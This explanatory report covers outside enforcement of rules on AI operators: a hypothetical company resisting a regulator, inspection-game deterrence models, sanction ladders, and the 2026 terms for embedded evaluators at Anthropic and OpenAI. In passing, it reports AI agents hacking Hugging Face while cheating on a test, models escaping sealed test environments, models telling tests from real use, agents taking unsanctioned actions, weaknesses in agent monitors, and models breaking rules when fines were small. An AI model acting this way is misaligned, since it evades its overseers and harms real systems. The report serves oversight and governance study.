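# Enforcing rules on AI operators who resist outside control

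## What does it mean to enforce rules on an AI operator from outside?

Outside enforcement of AI rules means making a company, government agency or state that runs an AI system follow a rule, when the enforcer takes no orders from it. Bank supervisors and arms inspectors have long worked this way, but the practice is new in AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most of what companies do to manage the risks of their models is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of those practices into legal duties. A voluntary promise is easy to supervise while the company wants to keep it. Enforcement methods differ most in what happens when a company no longer wants to comply.

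### Operators, outside bodies and who commands whom

An *operator* is the company, agency or state that runs an AI system and can change or stop it. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the word more broadly to include importers and distributors, many of which could not alter a model. The narrower sense suits enforcement better because an order is of little use unless the recipient can carry it out.

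An *outside body* supervises AI operators or enforces rules on them, and takes its orders from someone other than the operators. *Supervision* is finding out what an operator does and judging it against a rule. *Enforcement* is making the operator follow the rule, by a penalty, by denying it something it needs, or by force. Many bodies supervise operators but cannot enforce rules on them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that regulate AI without hosting a leading developer, which excludes the United States and China. Eleven of the twenty have a body that evaluates AI models, but only one of these bodies, the European AI Office, can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models and publishes results but cannot make a company change a model.

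A body is outside the operator when it is under *external command*, meaning that someone other than the operator directs its staff, pays them and can dismiss them. If a manager at the company can tell an inspector to skip a room, the manager controls what gets inspected. If the company pays the inspector's salary or can end the contract, the inspector may well lose the job over an unwelcome finding. A body can be called external and still be under the operator's control. Google set up an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 and shut it down less than two weeks later, after internal criticism and bad publicity (Chesterman, 2021, *Weapons of Mass Disruption*).

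Being commanded from outside the AI companies is also not enough to make a body an enforcer. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior US officials that reports to him and his chief of staff, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). No AI company commands it. Its head, Jay Clayton, said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", as MeriTalk (2026) reported, but for now the group is advisory, and its first task is to write recommendations within 120 days. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the published material that gave the group a role in enforcing the safety pledge that six companies had just signed.

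Even a body with real powers can lose its independence without any change to its chain of command. Chesterman describes regulatory capture as overseers identifying more closely with the aims and problems of the firms they oversee, so that they can no longer do the job independently or effectively. AI oversight seems prone to capture because inspectors may need a company's engineers to explain its log files and may also hope to work there later.

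### Weights, chips and copies

A trained AI model is a set of files containing its *weights*, the numbers fixed by training. Anyone with a copy can run the model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Making those files for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic), while running the model may take only a few, by Barnett's figures. *Compute* is the general word for these chips and the processing they do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and someone who steals the weights can reproduce the model's capabilities without spending any of that money.

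An outside body is far more likely to find a training run than a copy in use. Large training runs need large data centres, while a copy can run on a small cluster in a rented room. Barnett notes that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are currently in relatively few large data centres. He concludes that governments worried about a dangerous model would do much better to prevent its training than to contain it afterwards. That conclusion depends on how models are built today, and he expects it to weaken as developers learn to train with less compute.

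How the company offers the model matters as much. A *hosted* model's weights stay on servers the company controls. Users send requests over the internet, and the company can stop answering them. With an *open-weight* model, the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterward. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the resulting risks spread internationally and irreversibly, and that users can remove the model's built-in safeguards with relative ease.

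Switching off a hosted model does not destroy it. The company still has the weights and can switch the model on again, perhaps only for its own staff. It could promise to delete the weights, but Barnett argues that a state may be unable to prove to other states that every copy is gone, even when it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that copies also complicate monitoring, since an inspector has to monitor every running copy to know how people use a model. The report describes confining the weights to a few buildings from training onward as promising, but warns that security good enough to hold them there against the most capable states could take many years to build.

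### Five steps from a rule to compulsion

Enforcement has five steps. First, a government or treaty sets a rule. Second, somebody detects a breach. Third, an authority finds that the breach occurred and that the operator is responsible for it. Fourth, the authority issues an order. Fifth, if the operator refuses, the authority compels it to comply. *Resistance* is any act by which the operator avoids outside control at any of these steps, from delay, lawsuits and concealment to open refusal.

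A hypothetical company, Tarnholm, hosts a model called Wren. Its country's law forbids offering a model that can break into a power company's control systems without expert help, and the regulator wants Wren withdrawn.

Tarnholm can resist most easily before there is any rule to break. Its lobbyists can ask for "should" in place of "shall", a later starting date, or a ban on misuse in place of a ban on the capability. Real rules often look as if such requests had succeeded, whatever the actual reason. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the provisions in their sample are in binding law. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern what someone does with an AI system and 24 concern what the system can do. This difference matters a lot to Wren because a tester can check a capability before release, while a ban on misuse applies only once somebody has misused the model. None of the 127 sets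 a capability threshold at which it takes effect, so the invented law in Tarnholm's case is more exact than the real ones.

Next the regulator has to learn what Wren can do. Tarnholm can deny access, provide a less dangerous version for testing, or hide revealing logs from inspectors. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the strong powers European authorities have against this: unannounced inspections, entry to business premises, full access to documentation and datasets and, under certain conditions, access to source code. But someone has to be responsible for looking. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, 56 percent of the 127 prohibitions don't specify who would notice a breach. Of the rest, only 14 percent, or about eight prohibitions, identify a monitor other than the regulated party. These figures cover only what the legal texts specify, so an authority may be watching anyway. Bengio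 and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a tester could miss a dangerous capability even if the company hides nothing.

If the regulator's testers get Wren to break into a simulated control system, the regulator still has to make a finding based on that evidence. Tarnholm can attack the test method, produce its own experts, argue that the testers' added software caused the break-in, or sue. Delay is very useful to a company that replaces its models every few months, because a finding that survives its last appeal after two years may concern a model that nobody uses any more.

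The next measure is the *corrective order*, a binding instruction to change, restrict or withdraw an AI system. Under the EU AI Act, withdrawing a system means preventing one in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Getting it back from those who already have it, or disabling their use of it, is a "recall". An order for withdrawal alone would therefore leave existing customers with Wren and, read literally, would let Tarnholm keep running it internally. Tarnholm can also ask for extensions, relaunch Wren under a new name with small changes, or send the weights to an affiliate abroad. Worst of all, it can publish the weights just before the deadline. A careful regulator would probably first order the company to keep the weights where they are.

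An order also has to be complete. Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty to report serious incidents needs an addressee, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence, and that nobody can enforce it in practice if one is missing. Only three of the reporting provisions in their sample state both a time limit and a consequence. A withdrawal order without a deadline is unenforceable in practice for the same reason.

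If Tarnholm still refuses, the regulator can act only against what is within its reach. It can fine the company if the company has money in the country. It can turn to a *chokepoint*, a supplier or service that the operator needs and that the outside body can cut off, such as the firm that rents Tarnholm its servers. It can also ask the police to enter the data centre. Regulators usually start with milder measures and escalate slowly, though a policy quoted in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) allows the strongest powers to be used at once in serious cases. The same study observes that regulators often state or imply that a firm which followed their guidance will only have to correct the failure for the future. Tarnholm can pay the fine and carry on, or move abroad and serve the same users from there. It can also cut off the country's hospitals, leaving them to complain to the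 minister. The prospect of a penalty might have changed its mind earlier, depending on how likely and how severe the penalty looked.

Tarnholm needs only one of these moves to work, and will presumably pick the easiest. For a company with good lawyers, that is often delay. A state that runs its own AI project can keep inspectors out of the country.

### Four designs for the outside body

*Embedded evaluators* are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff. They have no authority over anyone there and can only refuse their approval or speak out. A civil regulator has its own inspectors and can set binding rules for companies that do business in its territory. It can refuse them permission to sell, and it can take money, documents and product samples. An armed inspectorate or police force has officers who may enter against the owner's will, seize servers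 and chips, and arrest people. A coalition of states relies on whatever its member governments agree to lend it. It can withhold trade, chips and market access or, in the extreme case, use military force.

The coalition differs from the others in its authority over those who resist. Domestic law assumes a hierarchy, with subjects under a sovereign, whereas international law assumes notional equals, as Chesterman puts it. A company that defies its regulator is defying a superior, but a government that turns away another country's inspectors may deny that they ever had any authority. The literature review *International AI Institutions* describes two very different answers to this problem. Trager and others propose that an international organisation certify each jurisdiction's oversight of AI, with trade barriers against those that fail. Nindler proposes an enforcement agency backed, in extreme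 cases, by force under the UN Security Council's powers.

In practice the designs depend on each other. An evaluator's alarming report has no effect unless a regulator can act on it, and a regulator locked out of a data centre needs the police, whose powers normally end at the national border.

### When the AI system disobeys its operator

Tarnholm resisted through its managers and lawyers. An AI system that acts against its operator's instructions is a separate problem, though people easily confuse the two because both look like AI escaping control. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases, over ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Nobody had told the agents to do this, so a rule against giving such instructions would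 not have prevented any of the cases.

The law can still hold the operator responsible. Speaking of AI products that hack websites, Clayton said, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk. Chesterman similarly concludes that states are responsible for the AI systems their agencies use, even when a system goes beyond its intended protocols. He also suggests a global requirement that an AI system's conduct remain traceable to some entity with a presence in at least one state. Regulators would then have someone to address, though the requirement wouldn't give that entity control over the system.

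When a regulator orders an operator to shut down an AI, the operator's own engineers have to do it. To shut Wren down, Tarnholm's staff must know where every copy is running, and Wren must be unable to prevent the shutdown. If copies were running on servers that Tarnholm could not find or reach, the company could fail to comply even if it wanted to, and a larger fine would not change that. The regulator would have to turn to whoever did have control, such as the owners of those servers or the network companies that connect them. Barnett classes the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse, so this may be a poor fallback.

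Penalties are still useful here, mainly before a company loses control of its systems, because they give it a reason to keep control. They also give it a reason to claim falsely that it has lost control. A company that does not want to switch off a profitable model can say that the system acted on its own and that the engineers are doing their best. The regulator needs its own access to the logs and the machines to check whether this is true.

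## When does the threat of inspection and punishment change an operator's choice?

A company considering breaking a rule can compare what it would gain with what it would lose if caught. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) builds an economic theory of law enforcement on that comparison. In this theory, people commit offences when they expect to do better that way than by putting the same time and resources into something else, and their motives can be ordinary. The theory probably fits a company with finance staff to estimate gains and losses better than it fits most burglars, although the managers who decide to break the rule may have left by the time the company is punished.

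### How likely does detection have to be?

Suppose Tarnholm wants to go on selling Wren although the law forbids it. Call the gain from an undetected breach *g*. If the regulator catches the company, the company loses *g* and also pays a penalty *F*. Let π be the probability that the regulator inspects, and β the probability that an inspection detects a breach, so that the chance of detection overall is πβ. Tarnholm then expects (1 − πβ)*g* − πβ*F* from the breach and nothing from compliance. Compliance pays when

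πβ > *g* / (*g* + *F*).

If the gain is $1bn and the fine is $0.6bn, πβ has to exceed 1/1.6, or 0.625. If inspections detect only half of all breaches (β = 0.5), πβ is at most 0.5, so the threat fails even if the regulator inspects every time. If the penalty also includes an order to withdraw Wren that would cost Tarnholm a further $3bn in lost customers, *F* becomes $3.6bn. πβ then only has to exceed about 0.22, so an inspection rate above about 0.43 is enough.

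At that rate, a company that broke the rule would still get away with it 78 percent of the time. It complies because the penalty in the other 22 percent of cases would be so large. This is good enough for a regulator who wants fewer breaches, but much less reassuring for one who fears that a single breach could cause a catastrophe.

The result depends on the regulator taking back the gain. Becker's offender keeps it and pays a single punishment *f*, which corresponds to *g* + *F* here. If Tarnholm could keep what it had earned from Wren and paid only the $3.6bn, the required inspection rate would rise to about 0.56. The size of the gain matters more. A company that expects Wren to win it a whole market might put *g* at $20bn, and πβ would then have to exceed 0.85 to deter it. To keep that threshold from rising, the penalty would have to grow with the gain, but the law usually caps fines,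 and no company can pay more than it owns.

Inspectors also make mistakes in the other direction. Suppose an inspection wrongly finds a breach at a compliant company with probability α, and the company then pays *F*. Compliance now has an expected cost of its own, πα*F*, and the condition becomes

*g* < π[β(*g* + *F*) − α*F*].

With α = 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, π has to exceed about 0.52. If α is above 0.36, Tarnholm does better by breaking the rule even if the regulator inspects every time. If α is as high as β, inspection doesn't distinguish offenders from anyone else, so no penalty deters, however large. Accuracy therefore helps the regulator as much as the company. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) also describes avoiding false alarms as clearly in both parties' interest.

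Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a state under an arms-control treaty, but in his version the inspected party loses less from a false alarm than from a proven breach. A fast and fair appeal would reduce the loss from a false alarm. If it cut Tarnholm's loss to $0.5bn, the required inspection rate would drop back to about 0.44. A right of appeal can therefore strengthen deterrence, as long as companies can't use it mainly for delay.

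### The operator chooses where to hide

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains why a regulator usually shouldn't calculate β as an average over all its methods. Someone who wants to hide a violation needs to get past only one part of the inspection system and will pick the part where detection is least likely, so the system as a whole detects violations about as well as its weakest part. If inspectors would find Wren 90 percent of the time in Tarnholm's own data centre but 10 percent of the time on rented servers abroad, β is close to 0.1, and the $3.6bn penalty no longer deters at any inspection rate. The rule doesn't hold when the easiest place to hide is too expensive to use, or when a company spreads small violations over several places.

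Repeated inspection helps if the breach lasts long enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls and notices a fault in a checked control 80 percent of the time. The chance of finding a particular fault is 0.32 in a single audit and 0.686 over three yearly audits. The book recommends prioritizing a higher detection rate within each audit over changing how often audits take place, for instance by using automated checks that cost almost nothing to repeat. This seems right for AI because the offending model may be gone before the second yearly audit.

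### What if the inspector also calculates?

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected that Becker's approach treats the police like the weather, which doesn't depend on what people do. Police patrol more when drivers speed and less when they behave. So a company can't look up a fixed inspection rate, because the rate depends on the regulator's own calculation.

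That calculation is short. Let an inspection cost the regulator *c*, let an undetected breach do harm *d*, and let companies break the rule at rate *v*. A regulator that stays at home expects harm of *vd*. One that inspects pays *c* and still misses a share of the breaches, so it expects to lose *c* + *v*(1 − β)*d*. The two are equal when

*v* = *c* / (β*d*).

If companies broke the rule more often than this, the regulator would always inspect, and companies would stop. If they broke it less often, the regulator would stop inspecting to save money, and companies would start again. The only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side acts unpredictably at a rate that leaves the other with no reason to change. Companies violate at the rate just given, and the regulator inspects at the rate π = *g* / [β(*g* + *F*)], at which a company does equally well whether it complies or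 violates.

The penalty *F* appears only in the formula for the inspection rate. A larger fine lets the regulator inspect less often, and in equilibrium companies break the rule just as often as before. Tsebelis draws this conclusion about regulated industries.

Suppose an inspection costs $50m, an undetected breach does $1bn of harm, and β is still 0.5. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the regulator can commit to an inspection rate in advance.

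| Penalty and inspection policy | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6bn | 100% | 100% | $550m |
| $3.6bn | 43% | 10% | $100m |
| $8bn | 22% | 10% | $100m |
| $3.6bn, rate fixed in advance | 43% | 0% | $22m |
| $8bn, rate fixed in advance | 22% | 0% | $11m |

Raising the penalty from $0.6bn to $3.6bn does reduce the share of companies that violate the rules, from all of them to one in ten, because the smaller penalty could not deter anyone. Tsebelis's result applies only to increases beyond the point where the threat starts to work. Past that point, he argues, a legislature that wants fewer violations should change inspectors' incentives. Cutting the cost of an inspection from $50m to $5m would lower the violation rate from 10 percent to 1 percent. The harm *d* affects the violation rate only to the extent that the regulator cares about it.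 A captured agency that gives a missed breach half its true weight would see twice as many violations.

### Committing to an inspection rate

*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes a way out of this equilibrium called leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it before the other side moves. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that, over a series of inspections, an inspector who leads uses the same inspection rate as in the mixed equilibrium, but the inspected party now complies for certain. At that rate, compliance and violation are equally good for the inspected party. If it chose violation, the inspector could announce a slightly higher rate and make compliance strictly better. Tsebelis claimed that his result holds even when one side moves first. In von Stengel's version, his inspection rate still holds, but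 the inspected party no longer commits violations.

The regulator has to keep its promise even after Tarnholm complies, when every inspection costs $50m and finds nothing. The finance ministry may object to the expense. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport were bringing in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus, who analyses the case, points out that checking every passenger would make everybody pay the fare and bring in no fines. Fine revenue is therefore a poor measure of an inspectorate. He also thinks the Munich checks weren't truly random, because habitual fare-dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors.

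Von Stengel's solution is a roulette wheel or another random device whose odds both sides can verify. For an AI regulator this could mean a public lottery that picks the companies and dates, with a budget that ministers can't cut halfway through the year. In his model the inspected party can count the visits, so it complies while any inspections remain and then breaks the rule in every remaining period, for as long as it has something to gain. A regulator known to have money for four inspections a year should probably not use them all by June.

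A fixed inspection rate can also become too low over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two rival countries, each of which could gain by secretly resuming. Both will accept the pause when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either of them gains from cooperation. But the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat would reach the frontier sooner and leave the other side less time to respond. In Gan's example, the weaker country needs 12 months to catch up at the start and only 5.74 months two years later. The required monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. Gan assumes the payoffs and takes several key inputs from a published scenario, so these dates aren't forecasts. Similarly,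 if new chips or training methods made a forbidden model easier to build in secret, a domestic inspection rate that parliament chose three years earlier might no longer deter operators.

### Does certainty deter more than severity?

In the basic condition, raising πβ by a given percentage has the same effect as raising everything a caught company loses by that percentage, but a fine is only part of that loss. With the earlier $1bn gain and $0.6bn fine, and a detection chance of 0.4, doubling the fine lowers the detection chance needed for deterrence from 0.625 to about 0.45, which is still above 0.4. Doubling the detection chance to 0.8 instead would deter the company. This alone would make the certainty of punishment look like a stronger deterrent than its severity wherever fines are small compared with the profits at stake.

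Becker cites early estimates by Smigel and by Ehrlich, who compared US states on seven serious crimes. Both a higher chance of conviction and a heavier punishment went with fewer offences, and the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Becker read this as a sign that offenders like risk. Such comparisons can't easily separate cause from effect, because states may also toughen their penalties in response to rising crime. Nagin reviewed the evidence for the US National Academy of Sciences in 1978 and found it too weak for firm policy conclusions. Tsebelis cites this finding with approval and takes the lack of a clear effect as indirect support for his theorem. That reading is generous, because poor data would also show no clear effect, and the panel for which Nagin wrote still thought the evidence favoured a deterrent effect over none.

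*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) describes a randomised experiment with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters led people to declare more of the income that only they could report. They had no effect on income that employers and banks reported to the authority, where there was already almost no evasion. The threat of inspection worked, but independent reporting by third parties seems to have worked better. An AI regulator might get similar information by requiring cloud companies to report their large customers, though AI developers with legal departments are very different from Danish taxpayers.

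Laboratory studies also partly test the inspection game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarizes findings that higher punishments led inspectors to inspect less, as Tsebelis would expect, but that offenders responded to the punishments more strongly than they would in the mixed equilibrium. Larger fines may therefore reduce violations, at least among people playing for laboratory stakes.

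Adding a small penalty to a rule can reduce compliance. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve language models the job of purchasing assistant in a simulated company. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When the instructions stated that the law required a certified supplier and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 percent to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48 percent for Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100 percent. Becker's theory can't explain the drop, because even a small expected fine makes a breach worth less than it would be with no fine.

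The opposite failure occurred in another version, where the instructions described the rule as optional, the audit as likely and the fine as $7,200, three times the saving. Compliance was cheaper, yet Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18 percent of the time. Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect of the small fine with Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres (2000), where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. A language model's choice of toner cartridges is weak evidence about how a company's board would behave, but it is more direct evidence about operators that leave such decisions to AI agents. Those operators may respond very differently to the same fine depending on the model they use.

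### The ladder of sanctions

Becker noticed that his theory seems to recommend catching very few offenders and punishing those few extremely severely. If offenders care only about the expected punishment, this saves money on police without weakening deterrence. One drawback he mentions is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is too harsh. A regulator has the same problem with a sanction that would hurt too many bystanders.

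Suppose the only serious power over Tarnholm is to shut down every model it runs. This would cost the company $20bn, but it would also cut off hospitals, so Tarnholm puts the chance that the minister would approve it after a proven breach at 5 percent. If the minister refuses, the company keeps its gain. With β = 0.5, even constant inspection gives at most a 0.025 chance of detection followed by punishment, and deterrence needs about 0.048. A smaller penalty of $3.6bn, combining a fine with an order to withdraw Wren, would deter at an inspection rate of about 0.48 if the regulator imposed it after nine out of ten proven breaches. Coalitions of states have the same problem when they must agree before they act. In the model of *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), an adversary attacks whenever the coalition's probability of retaliating is below *B*/(*B* + *C*), where *B*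 is the adversary's gain from attacking and *C* is its loss from retaliation.

Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), proposed a ladder of sanctions, which they drew as a pyramid because regulators should use the lower steps most. The steps, in order, are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and withdrawal of the licence. A company that keeps resisting moves up, and one that starts to cooperate moves down. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that punishing first would antagonise companies that were willing to comply, while relying on persuasion alone would let unwilling ones take advantage. The severe sanctions at the top make persuasion at the bottom more effective. The middle steps ensure the regulator always has a next measure it could plausibly use.

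The ladder has two weaknesses for AI. First, it is slow. Six steps of three months each take a year and a half, and by then Tarnholm may have earned most of what Wren was ever going to earn. A regulator can respond faster by skipping steps, as some regulators' policies already allow in serious cases. Skipping makes most sense when a breach can't be undone, so a warning letter is a bad response to a company that is about to publish a dangerous model's weights. Second, the early steps may include the kind of small fine that a rich company treats as a fee. A regulator can deal with this by giving every fine a deadline, after which a restriction on the product follows automatically.

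### What if the operator can't comply?

Everything so far assumes that operators break rules because they benefit from it. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), doubted this for states and their treaties. They argued that states mostly sign treaties they mean to keep, and that most breaches happen because the text is ambiguous, because a government lacks the money or expertise to carry it out, or because change takes time. For such failures they recommended what scholars now call *management*, which consists of open reporting, help with resources, and procedures to settle what the text means. They thought sanctions were costly, hard to agree on and mostly irrelevant.

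Downs, Rocke and Barsoom agreed in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance was high, but suggested that this was because governments choose which treaties to write, and many treaties require little more than the parties would have done anyway. They called an agreement *deep* if it moves states far from what they would otherwise do. A deeper agreement makes cheating more tempting, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. On this view, good compliance without punishment may only show that the rules were shallow.

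Under the deterrence condition, a $0.6bn fine deters Tarnholm from breaking a rule that costs $10m to follow once the chance of detection passes 1.6 percent. If the rule costs $1bn to follow, that chance must pass 62.5 percent. A company that had already written a safety policy will comply perfectly with a law telling it to publish one, but this doesn't show how it would react to an order to withdraw its best product.

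Both sides are probably right about different rules. Many AI rules are so vague about who must do what, and by when, that a well-meaning company could break them by accident. A small developer may also have nobody who knows how to run the required tests. Fines do little to fix either problem. But the rules that matter most for dangerous models are deep in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because they require companies to give up large profits or a lead over competitors. The case for management alone is weak for those rules.

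A company that doesn't want to comply has a strong incentive to say that it can't. The regulator can test the claim by offering what the company says it lacks, such as a written interpretation of the rule, an engineer or three more months, and then inspecting again. A company that really was unable to comply should accept the help and improve. If the company refuses the help, or takes it and carries on as before, the regulator has good grounds to move on to a sanction.

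## What can evaluators working inside an AI company see and publish?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company to check its safety work, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same on 12 September. According to Reuters, Amodei said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

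The promises followed a summer of security incidents involving AI models. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of real organisations, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts. Outsiders could study OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face attack only with the company's permission.

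Embedded evaluators can make it more likely that someone outside the company learns of a breach. The main penalty they bring is publicity, so a company that controls what they publish also controls that penalty.

### The October dispute over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

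Anthropic answered that the story did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators who had worked with it before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions. Neither reply really contradicts the story. Anthropic confirmed that it reserves the right to approve some evaluators' reports, and a company where nearly everything is confidential can come close to vetoing a report by redacting confidential information.

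A company can also influence a report without deleting anything from it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how people could lose control of AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They then changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting and redacting. Evaluators would still face that risk if companies were banned from vetoing reports.

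### What METR can see at Anthropic

By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened, and a week later it announced its terms. Reuters reported that Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

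Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

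The exclusion of architecture could be important because people's ability to monitor a model depends partly on whether it reasons in readable text or in numbers that nobody can interpret. The model's design partly determines which it uses. An evaluator who cannot examine the design has to infer the answer from other evidence or rely on what the company says.

METR had seen non-public material at Anthropic before it got these terms. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which deals with Anthropic's February risk report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where this evidence informed its conclusions, so that readers would know which ones they couldn't fully check. METR also publishes unwelcome findings. In March 2026, it reported that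 one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic also had a Claude model review one of its risk assessments. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model objected that the company had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment when it could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. METR, which is a separate organization, can now make the same kind of complaint.

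### OpenAI's narrower terms

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of the assessors at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
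| Can reach | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessors | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to agreed claims | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests and transcripts |
| Stays closed | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | What OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds | Anything OpenAI declines to add on request |
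| Limits on publication | Redactions in predefined categories | Redactions of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. The narrower scope would make it easier to hide a problem from METR, since the assessment doesn't cover faults in other training runs. Goodfire analyses a model's internal computations, and its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

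The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The company presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House accord of late September and did not mention the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot.

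Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran in the public ChatGPT setup, according to Tom's Guide. The behaviour that most needs outside scrutiny may therefore be rare in anything a customer can use. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question management about them. The public will not see findings about an internal model unless OpenAI releases that model.

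OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI if an employee is mistaken, and it also lets the company keep a true but awkward statement out of the report if Apollo can't establish it independently. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

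### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but that it did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

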